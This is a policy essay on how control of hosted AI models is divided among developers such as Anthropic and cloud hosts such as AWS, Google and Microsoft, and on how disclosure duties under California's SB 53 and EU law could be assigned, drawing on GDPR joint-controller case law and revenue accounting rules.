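Suppose an attacker sends 300 versions of a dangerous request, 100 each through Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google's cloud. Anthropic can examine only the 100 on its own platform. Unless the companies compare records, none of them will see that the requests belong to one campaign.

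AWS ordinarily controls which customers can use a model. When a customer first calls a model sold through the AWS marketplace, AWS tries to enable the model automatically, and it may suspend customers who break its rules or don't answer its questions. But Anthropic decides which customers qualify to use Fable without data retention and which partners can use the Mythos models, which lack some of Fable's safeguards. Both companies also set terms of use.

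### Google and Microsoft

Google's arrangement for Claude appears similar to Amazon's. Anthropic's terms state that Google hosts and manages the platform, then called Vertex AI, and that Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or outputs. In newer pages, Anthropic calls the platform Agent Platform and says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. It doesn't say there whether Google's staff review flagged requests as AWS's staff do.

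Microsoft sells Claude through a service called Foundry, but according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Anthropic hosts and runs the model, processes the data and sets the retention policy. Microsoft provides the platform and the billing. A forum answer is weaker evidence than a contract, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's terms, which list only Amazon's and Google's platforms as hosted by the cloud provider.

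Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself. It stated in its 2025 documentation that it hosted the models in its Azure cloud, that the service didn't connect to any service operated by OpenAI, and that OpenAI couldn't see customers' prompts. Microsoft supplied the content filters and monitored for abuse. It let some approved customers opt out of human review.

A business that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude on Microsoft's cloud therefore keeps the same supplier, but the model's developer can now see its prompts. In the disclosure terms used so far, Claude in Foundry is close to a direct service, while OpenAI's models there are cloud copies.

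### A model on the customer's own machines

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own data centre gains almost complete control of it. The company holds the weights, chooses any filters, sees all the prompts and decides which of its staff can use the model. The developer can publish a better version but can't make the company install it, and can't recall the old one. The developer is likely to keep only the power to set terms of use through the licence.

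A closed model can also run on a customer's premises. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. The system would use Nvidia chips with encryption intended to keep outsiders from reading the customer's prompts and to protect the model from unauthorised access. If the encryption works, a customer can have the weights in its building without being able to copy or alter them. A rule based only on where the weights are would treat this customer like one that had downloaded an open model.

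The table shows who holds each power in the five arrangements. The evidence is strongest for Bedrock. The column for Google's cloud relies on Anthropic's documents. The Microsoft columns rely on the forum answer for Claude and on the 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models.

| Power | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Google's cloud | Claude in Foundry | OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Open-weight model on a customer's machines |
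|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the copy in use | AWS | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | Customer |
| Runs inference | AWS | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | Customer |
| Chooses safeguards | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic, perhaps with Google | Anthropic, perhaps with Microsoft | Microsoft | Customer |
| Sees prompts and outputs | AWS, for models that require review | Google, for models that require retention | Anthropic | Microsoft | Customer |
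| Admits and removes customers | AWS, and Anthropic for restricted models | Google, and Anthropic for restricted models | Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft | Customer |
| Updates or withdraws a version | AWS, at Anthropic's request | Google, probably at Anthropic's request | Anthropic | Microsoft, from versions OpenAI supplies | Customer |
| Sets terms of use | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic and Microsoft | Microsoft, within its agreement with OpenAI | Developer, through the licence |

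### Apple and Gemini

Apple's five new models all carry its brand, but people outside Apple and Google can't yet establish who controls each one. Apple's executives say the company trained four of them itself. Those four are Apple's models, so a rule about partners running Google's model wouldn't apply to them. The fifth runs in Google's cloud, and public information doesn't show conclusively who trained it.

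If Google trained the fifth model and runs it for Apple, the case resembles API resale. Google would hold the weights and operate the service, while users would see only Apple's name. If Apple trained it, Google may only be renting out servers, and Apple would be the developer of a direct service. Apple might also run its own software on machines in Google's buildings. Google could then own the servers without being able to see any prompts.

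Safety information doesn't settle the matter either. The joint announcement in January contained no test results. Google publishes model cards (short documents on a model's abilities, limits and tests) for Gemini, and Apple has published technical reports on earlier generations of its own models. Neither would show how a Gemini-based model behaves after Apple adapts it for Siri. It is unconfirmed whether either company has published test results for the fifth model.

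The phone carries Apple's name, but a contract that neither company has published determines who can alter the model, read the requests or withdraw a version. A rule based on control would have to require the companies to disclose at least those terms to a regulator.

### Who modifies a model when a customer fine-tunes it

The EU comes closest to using one of the seven powers as a legal test, though only for modified models. When a customer sends training examples and the host does the training, it is hard to judge which of them modified the model. The European Commission says in a footnote to its guidelines that the answer depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API".

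Suppose a customer uploads 50,000 legal documents to a developer's fine-tuning service. The developer's software adjusts the weights and stores the result, and the customer can only send requests to the tuned model. Because the developer controls the weights throughout, the Commission could decide that the developer made the modification. The customer then wouldn't be a downstream modifier, and the one-third compute threshold wouldn't apply to it, however much training it paid for. If the customer instead received the weights from the developer and trained them on its own machines, it would clearly be the modifier.

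The footnote is harder to apply to Bedrock, where a customer can tune another company's model. AWS says it keeps the tuned copy and, by default, encrypts it with keys that customers can't view, manage or use. But AWS didn't choose the training examples or design the original model. If AWS counted as the modifier because it stores the weights, the duty would fall on the company that knows least about the change.

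The insecure-code experiment showed that the content of the training examples can matter more than possession of the weights. The person who chose the examples could explain why the model changed, unlike a host that only stored the weights. The Commission was therefore right to treat control of the weights as one factor rather than the whole test. The footnote gives limited support to a wider rule requiring whoever holds the weights to report.

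### Three possible rules

Lawmakers could use the seven powers to define which deployments are the developer's own. The three rules below are proposals for testing the idea, and no state or EU law uses them.

- Under an any-power rule, a deployment is the developer's own if the developer holds at least one of the seven powers, alone or with the host.
- Under a decisive-power rule, a deployment is the developer's own if the developer holds the one power that the law treats as most important.
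- Under a suspension rule, a deployment is the developer's own if the developer can stop the service for its users, either directly or by giving an instruction that the host has to follow.

In a direct service, an API resale or a hosted fine-tune, the developer runs the model and can switch it off, so all three rules assign the deployment to the developer. The rules differ on models that run elsewhere. In the table, the power to run inference determines who controls the deployment.

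| Deployment | Any-power rule | Decisive-power rule | Suspension rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Developer's own | Not its own | Probably its own |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Developer's own | Not its own | Probably its own |
| Claude in Foundry | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer's own |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Probably its own | Not its own | Unclear |
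| Open-weight model on a customer's machines | Its own if the licence restricts use | Not its own | Not its own |

The any-power rule excludes very few deployments. Even if Anthropic gave up its classifiers on Bedrock, it would continue to set terms of use there, so the deployment would still count as its own. But the rule oddly makes reporting on open models depend on their licences. Some licences forbid uses such as making weapons, and a developer using one would have to report on every downloaded copy of its model, although it couldn't find most of them. If it used the popular Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions, it might not have to report on any.

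It also treats very different amounts of control as equal, so writing a usage policy would bring the same reporting duty as running the servers. This might be acceptable for an inventory entry that only names the host, but it would be unreasonable for a usage count or incident report that depended on the host's logs.

Lawmakers would have to choose which power counts as control, and there are good arguments for more than one. Running inference is the most natural choice because the operator has the records and can act on them immediately. Carbon accountants who use operational control assign emissions to the operator for similar reasons. Outsiders can also check fairly easily who operates a service if the companies publish documentation like AWS's.

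A company that runs the servers may still have little say in how the model answers. Anthropic trained Claude, designed its classifiers and decided that some requests should go to Opus 4.8. If the law assigned a deployment to the company that controls the safeguards, Claude on Bedrock would be Anthropic's. If it assigned a deployment to the company that can see the prompts, Claude on Bedrock would have stopped being Anthropic's in 2026, when the data-sharing requirement ended, even though customers were using the same model on the same service.

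If the law treats inference as the decisive power, a developer can also easily report less by letting a partner run the servers. Under SB 53, the partner may have no duty to report in the developer's place. The decisive-power rule is therefore safe only in a law that also regulates hosts.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The suspension rule has been tested in practice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to SecurityBrief US, it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

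The models had been on Bedrock for three days when Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, because it couldn't enter AWS's accounts to remove them itself. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1. But access through other companies' clouds was still being restored after Anthropic's own service had resumed, which suggests that Anthropic had to rely on the hosts to turn the model back on.

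This is good evidence that Anthropic can get Claude suspended on Bedrock in practice, but weaker evidence that it has a right to insist on it. AWS had its own reasons to cooperate with a federal order, and it might respond differently if Anthropic wanted to withdraw a profitable model because of a disputed safety test. A regulator would need to read the contract to find out whether Anthropic has that right.

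It is less clear who controls OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Terms the two companies announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. With rights that long, Microsoft may be able to keep offering a version after OpenAI wants to withdraw it. OpenAI could still ask Microsoft to stop, but a request that Microsoft may refuse shouldn't count as a power to suspend the model.

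A workable suspension rule therefore needs to define "can suspend" more strictly. It could require that the developer be able to stop the service for all users within, say, 24 hours, without the host's consent at the time. A right to remove one abusive customer, or to end the contract with a year's notice, wouldn't be enough. A regulator could then apply the rule by reading one clause and perhaps asking for a test.

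A developer that can stop a service may not know what happens on it, though. Anthropic could ask AWS to withdraw Claude without having seen any of the requests that made withdrawal necessary. The suspension rule works better for deciding which deployments a developer should list than for deciding who should report facts from the logs.

### The shutdown disclosure that SB 53 lost

California nearly required developers to disclose part of this information. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an amendment that the bill's author had accepted. The amendment would have required each large developer to state in its published safety protocol whether it could promptly shut down copies of its models that it "owned and controlled".

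SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to have a shutdown capability. The 2025 amendment was milder because a developer could have answered that it had none. The committee recognised that nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model after release, so it limited the disclosure to models that remained under the developer's control.

The amendment covered only copies of a model that the developer both owned and controlled. Anthropic may own the rights to Claude, but AWS controls the copy on Bedrock, so Anthropic could have described the off switch on its own servers and left out Bedrock. The committee's summary refers more broadly to shutting down "the model", so readers might have expected Anthropic's answer to cover every copy. The amendment would have needed a second question to cover copies held by partners.

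The legislature passed the bill without the amendment. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but not to state whether they can shut anything down. It also no longer includes the phrase that limited the incident procedures to models "controlled by the large developer".

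In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list includes simpler disclosure requirements but doesn't mention the shutdown question. The change could reflect a deliberate objection to that question or a general effort to shorten the list of required contents. It shouldn't be read as a decision to exclude partners' copies from the act, since the definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for copying.

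### Giving up control to avoid disclosure

Any disclosure rule based on control gives developers a reason to give up control. Suppose a rule counts a deployment as the developer's own if the developer can suspend the model, and a developer's contract with a cloud provider lets it do so within 24 hours. When the contract comes up for renewal, the developer's lawyers delete that clause. The cloud provider continues to run the same model for the same customers, but the deployment no longer counts as the developer's own. The developer has fewer reports to write, but it can no longer stop the model if somebody discovers a serious danger.

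Tying disclosure duties to seeing prompts could also discourage monitoring. Many customers already want developers to see less of their data, as the complaints about Fable 5 show. Their reasons are often good. For example, a hospital may be legally unable to send patient records to another company. If seeing prompts also brought disclosure duties, developers would have a further reason not to monitor them, and the law would penalise the developers that watched most carefully for misuse.

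The test for control should include powers that a developer has reserved by contract, even if it never uses them. If Anthropic's terms let it review prompts from a cloud platform, a rule about visibility should apply even if Anthropic leaves that access switched off. IFRS 10 likewise counts an investor's power whether or not the investor has used it. Auditors can also check contract terms more easily than a developer's habits.

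Reserved powers don't cover the deleted clause, because the developer has kept no power. To cover that case, the law could also count powers that a developer chose to give away. Anthropic then could not move Bedrock outside its boundary by giving up the right to ask for a suspension.

The objection to this answer is that it can go too far. Every partner's deployment begins with the developer choosing to supply the model, and a developer that publishes its weights chooses to give up nearly all the powers at once. If every surrendered power counted, every deployment would be the developer's own. The rule would then cover the same deployments as California's definition of making a model available to a third party, and the test of control would add work without changing the result.

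A narrower version would count a surrendered power only if the developer could reasonably have kept it under that arrangement. A developer negotiating with a cloud provider can ask for a right to suspend, and Anthropic's experience with AWS suggests that hosts can act quickly on a request to suspend. If a developer left that right out of a similar contract, the deployment would therefore stay inside the boundary. A developer that transfers weights to a partner can at least reserve a right to end the licence and require deletion. With an open download, the developer couldn't enforce such a right against most users, so the surrendered power wouldn't count.

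Developers and regulators would still disagree about which powers a developer could reasonably have kept. A military customer might insist on a system that no outsider can switch off, and a small developer might have little bargaining power against Amazon. The law could put the burden on the developer to explain why it lacks a power, since the regulator wasn't at the negotiations.

A disclosure rule that counts powers a developer has given up shouldn't require the developer to take them back. If a hospital's prompts stay with AWS, Anthropic could list the deployment, name AWS as the company that monitors it and state that Anthropic can't read the prompts. The contract could require AWS to pass on what Anthropic needs for other reports. Anthropic would then gain nothing from giving up its remaining powers, and the hospital's records would stay with AWS.

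## When developer and partner share control

When control is split, as it is on Bedrock, a rule based on a single company having control will be incomplete. European data protection law already addresses split control by allowing two companies to be held responsible for the same activity, each for its own part. Accountants instead identify one company as the seller and treat the other as its agent. Neither set of rules covers who reports on the safety of an AI deployment, so the comparisons below are analogies.

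### Controllers and processors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts most duties on the controller, which is whoever determines, "alone or jointly with others", the purposes and means of processing personal data (roughly, why and how it is used). A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a factory sends its staff list to a payroll firm, the factory is the controller and the payroll firm is the processor. If the payroll firm then uses the list to advertise loans, it becomes a controller for that use.

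Under Article 26 of the GDPR, companies that jointly decide why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers. They must agree which of them will perform each duty, such as telling people what happens to their data, and must make the essence of that agreement available to those people. Whatever the agreement says, people can take a request about their data to either company.

The GDPR also requires a processor that learns of a data breach to tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. SB 53 does not require a host that isn't a frontier developer to tell the developer about an incident, although their contract may.

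### A fan page and a Like button

The Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience, and neither told the visitors. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page. The company objected that Facebook was processing the data.

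The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2018 (case C-210/16) that a company running a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data. Facebook "primarily" determined the purposes and means of the processing, according to the press release quoted in IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*. But the company had taken part by setting up the page and choosing criteria for the visitor statistics, such as its target audience. The data protection authority could therefore act against both the company and Facebook's German subsidiary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018).

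Two further points in the judgment matter for hosted models. A company can be a joint controller without access to the personal data, and the Wirtschaftsakademie received only anonymous figures. Joint controllers also don't have to share responsibility equally, because they may take part at different stages and to different degrees. The Court was applying a 1995 directive, but the lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his commentary, *CJEU, judgment of 5 June 2018, C-210/16, Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein*, that the principles carry over to Article 26 of the GDPR.

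A year later, in Fashion ID (C-40/17), the Court explained what it means to take part at different stages. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's Like button on its website. Whenever someone opened a page with the button, their browser sent Facebook an IP address and some technical details, even if they never clicked the button and had no Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop.

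The Court held that Fashion ID was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. The shop had made both possible by adding the button, and it gained publicity when people shared its products. It wasn't a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that. Its duties to inform visitors and, where the law required it, get their consent therefore covered only the collection and transfer.

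Together, the two judgments make it easy for a company to become jointly responsible but limit what it is responsible for. A boundary rule for AI could likewise cover both developer and partner, then specify which facts each must disclose.

### Contract labels

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, limits companies' freedom to settle these roles by contract. Under its Guidelines 07/2020, the roles depend on what each company actually does. A contract that calls a company a processor is useful evidence, but it doesn't count for much if the company makes a controller's decisions.

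Under the guidelines, only a controller may decide the "essential" means, which include the kind of data, whose data it is, how long to keep it and who may see it, but a processor can choose practical details such as the software. Two companies can be joint controllers without making a decision together, if their separate decisions complement each other and the processing couldn't happen in that form without both.

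On Bedrock, a business customer will usually be the controller of the personal data in its prompts, and AWS will be its processor. For some Claude models, however, AWS keeps data for 30 days and carries out human review. Most customers can't refuse either, and Anthropic requires the review. How long to keep data and who may read it are both essential means of processing, so there is a serious argument that AWS and Anthropic jointly control this monitoring, even though Anthropic can't see the prompts. AWS could reply that it monitors for abuse to protect its own service, which might make it the sole controller. A court would want to know how the companies chose the 30-day period.

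The Court's 2024 judgment on IAB Europe, an advertising association, supports the argument against Anthropic. The association required its members to follow its technical rules for recording people's consent choices. The Court found that it could be a joint controller with them even though it had no direct access to the data. The classifiers Anthropic requires resemble those rules because another company applies them to data that Anthropic doesn't receive. But the Court didn't hold the association automatically responsible for what its members later did with the data.

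### Dividing a deployment into stages

Applied to AI disclosure, the approach in privacy law would make each company answer for the stages it controls and require the two to agree on and publish who does what. Anthropic would answer for how it trained and tested Claude and for the design of its classifiers. AWS would answer for the security of its copy of Claude, the request logs and the review of flagged traffic. They would share responsibility for whether the classifiers work on AWS's servers, because Anthropic designs them and AWS runs them.

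The published agreement would be useful in itself. A bank that buys Claude on Bedrock could learn from one page who looks for abuse (AWS's staff, not Anthropic's) and where to send a warning. Today it has to piece this together from both companies' documentation, which changed within weeks of Fable 5's launch.

In API resale, the developer and partner divide control differently. The Lisbon firm that sells the Marta chatbot writes Marta's instructions, connects it to customers' documents and decides who may use it. Anthropic runs Claude and can see the requests, though it may not know what Marta is for. The firm's position is similar to Fashion ID's. By building Claude into its product, the firm causes its customers' questions to reach Anthropic, so it should be responsible for that choice and for how it presents the product. The firm doesn't control how Anthropic secures its servers and shouldn't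 have to report on them.

Some stages are harder to separate. The Court could separate them in Fashion ID because a data transfer has a clear beginning and end. If Marta gives a customer dangerous advice, the cause could be Claude's training, the firm's instructions or a combination of the two, so the companies would need to investigate together before either could say which stage had failed.

The bigger obstacle in the United States is that the stage rule relies on a law like the GDPR, which binds everyone who processes personal data within its scope. If California adopted the rule without extending SB 53 to hosts, Anthropic could truthfully leave out the logs, and there might be no one else required to report them.

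### Responsibility spread too thin

Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the Court on Fashion ID, warned against making too many parties responsible. If merely making the processing possible were enough, even the company that supplied the electricity might be a joint controller. Bobek also feared that when everyone is responsible, the party that should be held responsible can hide behind the others. In an AI supply chain, for example, a reseller could blame the cloud provider for missing an attack, the cloud provider could blame the developer's classifiers, and the developer could reply that it never saw the requests.

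Holding each party responsible only for its own stages meets the first half of this worry, since the electricity company decides nothing about the data. The GDPR addresses the second half by letting people enforce their rights against any joint controller, whatever the companies have agreed between themselves. Someone who suffers damage can also claim the full amount from any one controller responsible for it, and that controller can then recover the others' shares.

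Like product liability, these protections work better for compensation than for disclosure, so the stage rule needs a duty to share information as well as a duty to answer.

Later events in the fan page case give the critics some support. After the 2018 judgment, Facebook published a standard agreement for page owners in which it accepted primary responsibility for the audience statistics. German regulators found in 2019 that the agreement described the processing too vaguely. Page owners couldn't negotiate better terms, much as a small reseller can't rewrite a developer's terms. A German appeal court upheld the original order against the Wirtschaftsakademie in November 2021, ten years after the authority issued it.

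An AI regulator can't wait that long to learn who was watching for attacks on a model. A disclosure law could shorten the delay by setting a default for who is responsible. For instance, it could hold the developer responsible for the whole deployment until the two companies publish an agreement that assigns responsibility for every stage. The developer would then have a reason to finish the agreement quickly. The host might not, so the law would also have to require the host to take part.

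### Principal or agent

Accountants face a similar question when one company sells through another. Under the international revenue standard, IFRS 15, and its US equivalent, Topic 606, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and records the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges for another to supply the service is an agent and records only the share it earns.

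Control here means being able to direct the use of the service and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits. The standards give three indicators of control:

- The company is primarily responsible for delivering what the customer was promised.
- It bears inventory risk, for example because it bought the goods, or committed itself to buy them, before it had a customer.
- It has discretion over the price.

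None of the three is decisive, and an accountant has to weigh them against the main question of control. Inventory risk usually matters less for services, because a provider can't stockpile answers. A developer might still point to computing power it must pay for regardless of demand. Anthropic has commitments of this kind to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times, although the computing power is also for training.

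A company can be the principal without doing the work itself. For example, a cleaning company that sends a subcontractor's staff to an office can be the principal if it can direct the subcontractor to clean on its behalf. Similarly, a developer could in theory be the principal for a cloud copy that runs entirely on another company's servers.

Billing customers doesn't make a company the principal either. Reuters reports that at the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, but Anthropic says it contracts with those customers directly.

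Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. The two companies' accounts look very different depending on which one is the principal, even though the money moves in the same way.

| Principal | Developer's revenue | Partner's cut recorded as developer's expense | Developer keeps | Partner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $20 | $80 | $20 |
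| Cloud provider | $80 | $0 | $80 | $100 |

In the second row, the cloud provider records the $80 it pays the developer as a cost, so it keeps $20 in both rows. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $120 in the first row and $180 in the second, although the customer spent only $100. Revenue figures from different companies, like carbon figures that include a company's value chain, can't simply be added together.

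A reseller's product usually involves two separate sales. If the Lisbon firm charges a phone company $100 for Marta and pays Anthropic $20 for API use, the firm is very probably the principal in the sale of Marta, because it combines Claude with its own software, sets the price and answers to the phone company if Marta fails. It records $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. Anthropic is the principal in the sale of API access to the firm and records $20 as revenue.

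### How Anthropic and OpenAI record cloud sales

Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service, so it records the full $100. It puts the cloud companies' cut under sales, marketing and partnerships, according to Reuters, which saw the confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the filing, reports that this version also records cloud-marketplace sales in full.

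Anthropic clearly delivers the service when it runs Claude itself, as it does for Microsoft's Foundry and for its own platform on AWS. Its claim to deliver the service is weaker on Bedrock, where AWS runs the servers. To be the principal there, Anthropic would have to show either that it can direct AWS to provide the service on its behalf, or that it controls something else the customer is buying, such as the right to use Claude.

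OpenAI, by contrast, has regarded Microsoft as the primary provider for sales through the Azure cloud and recorded only its own 20% share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, a summary of reporting by The Information from March 2026. On a $100 sale through Azure, OpenAI would have recorded $20 where Anthropic would have recorded $100. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the numbers who estimated that counting cloud sales in full would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue.

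Those terms changed on April 27, 2026, when the two companies agreed that Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Unless Microsoft pays for the models in some other way, OpenAI now receives nothing from a new $100 sale on Azure. A regulator who used OpenAI's revenue to find its deployments could conclude that OpenAI had left Azure, even if customers were using its models there as much as before.

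Both treatments can be legitimate. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

The choice can change reported revenue by a lot. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its own share would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. Fees in 2025 fell within that range, at about $351 million, or roughly 8% of revenue. The effect seems to have grown since. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion, according to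 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If all of the increase went to the cloud companies, recording only its own share would have cut Anthropic's revenue by about 17%.

### Should the principal report the deployment as its own?

One argument for disclosure is that Anthropic should describe its control of a service consistently to investors and regulators. To record the full price of a cloud sale as revenue, it has to maintain that it controls the service before the customer gets it. It would be odd for Anthropic to then tell a safety regulator that the service belongs to AWS. On this argument, having enough responsibility for the service to count the customer's whole payment also makes Anthropic responsible for reporting on it.

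A rule based on this argument would be easy to check, because auditors already review how a company records its revenue. It would also discourage evasion. In the $100 example, a developer that wanted to drop the deployment from its safety reports would have to become an agent and give up $20 of reported revenue, which few companies would want to do while trying to sell shares. But the deterrent works only on a developer that records sales in full. OpenAI already recorded only its share of Azure sales, so the rule would have left those deployments out without reducing OpenAI's reported revenue.

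The opposing argument is that the two tests serve different readers. Investors want to know how large a company's sales are and who bears the loss if a customer is dissatisfied, while a safety official wants to know who can detect misuse and who can stop it. A developer may set the price and be responsible for the service but be unable to read any prompts, while a host that earns only a commission may have all the logs.

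Revenue rules also miss deployments that nobody pays for. A free chatbot can reach millions of people, and a model released for open download can spread around the world, without producing a sale to classify. Auditors focus on amounts large enough to affect investors, so they may not look closely at a small contract with a laboratory that does dangerous work.

The second argument is stronger if the accounting treatment is meant to settle the whole boundary. Claude on Bedrock and OpenAI's models on Azure both run in the cloud under the host's operation, and the developer can't monitor either directly. Under an accounting rule, the first would count as Anthropic's deployment and the second as Microsoft's. That difference would reflect how the companies describe their sales, and a safety official would learn little from it about the risks. It also wouldn't affect the duty to publish a transparency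 report under SB 53, since both developers have made their models available to a third party.

Consistency still justifies presuming that a deployment belongs on the developer's list if the developer records the cloud sale as principal. A regulator could then expect an explanation if the deployment is missing. Recording only its share of the sale wouldn't by itself excuse the developer from listing the deployment. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to list Bedrock, while whether OpenAI had to list Azure would depend on another test, such as whether it had made the model available.

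Anthropic's reasons for recording these sales in full may be more useful to a safety regulator than the accounting treatment itself. Axios expects the SEC to release its correspondence with Anthropic, which should include those reasons. If Anthropic argues that it can direct AWS to serve Claude on its behalf, a regulator could ask whether the same contract lets it direct AWS to preserve logs after an attack or to stop the service.

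## Dividing the report between developer and partner

A company can report only what it knows or can make others tell it, whatever the contract between developer and partner says about who directs a service. How to divide the reporting duties therefore depends partly on how much developers already know about what happens on their partners' servers.

### What usage studies leave out

Anthropic's Economic Index is a research series on how people use Claude. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for a week at a time. It found that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and that requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May.

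The study covers Anthropic's chat service, its Cowork and Claude Code tools, and API traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". Anthropic explains that the January edition covered the consumer service Claude.ai and the company's own API. These descriptions imply that the studies leave out Claude on Bedrock and Google's cloud, where Anthropic can't see the prompts. Anthropic's revenue from cloud companies doesn't show how much usage is missing.

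The missing traffic could also differ from the rest. In the June study, about 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations were personal. Cloud customers are mostly businesses, so the share for all uses of Claude is probably lower. Suppose 35% of conversations on Anthropic's own services and 5% on partners' clouds were personal, and the two groups were the same size. The true share would be 20%, and an official who applied the published figure to all uses of Claude would overstate it by 15 percentage points.

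Most developers publish less than Anthropic does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and how they build, release and monitor them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall is due to changes in the index, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter.

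Nine of the 13 companies named the five main channels through which they distribute their model. But the companies earned only 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact, which covers the products that contain the model and the people who use them. None published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

Some developers don't report usage because they don't have the information. IBM and the business software company Writer, the two highest scorers overall, both said they lacked information from deployers about how heavily people used their models and for what. Wan and colleagues award a point when a developer admits that it doesn't have a piece of information and names the company that does, so a high score on usage can partly reflect a company's openness about what it doesn't know.

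The Index also scores each company only as a developer. Amazon's score is for its own model, Nova Premier, so nothing AWS knows about Claude on Bedrock counts towards it. Microsoft, another large host, declined to take part.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible AI practice, found a similar pattern. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 model providers, this time including Microsoft. Their summary, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (Partnership on AI, 2026), concludes that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. They also found that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

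Company reports to investors don't fill the gap. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) examined the formal reports of 50 large companies, half of them in technology. Only 30% of the companies covered the risks and opportunities that arise when customers or others downstream use AI (44% of technology companies and 16% of the rest). These figures count any mention of the subject, so the share that gave useful detail must be smaller.

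### Information sent down the chain

European law already makes companies share information with each other, but mostly from model providers to the companies that build on their models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how signatories to the voluntary code do this. They must supply the standard documentation and answer requests for anything else a builder needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days.

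If the Marta chatbot kept misreading Portuguese tax rules, the Lisbon firm that sells it could use this right to ask Anthropic, which has signed the Code, whether Claude had known weaknesses in Portuguese legal text. Anthropic could withhold trade secrets but would otherwise have to send the information the firm needed.

The chapter doesn't require downstream companies to report back to the developer, so the Lisbon firm doesn't have to tell Anthropic how many people use Marta, what they use it for or whether it has hurt anyone. The developer must give documentation to companies that intend to integrate its model into an AI system, but that may not include a cloud provider that only sells access to the model. AWS can ask for documentation in its contract, but a smaller host might not get it.

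*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reads the Act as dividing documentation by layer. On this reading, a company using someone else's model can normally rely on the provider's summary of the training data and documents only what it controls, namely any data it used for fine-tuning and the documents its system retrieves. Paul and Nandy's software checks that the provider's summary exists and doesn't ask the company to describe training data it never had.

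They also give an example of why the second layer needs its own reporter. A company runs a financial advice chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after launch, the company rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody has changed the model's weights, so the developer's report on the model would still be accurate. Only the company running the chatbot could notice the increase.

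### The EU's list of distribution channels

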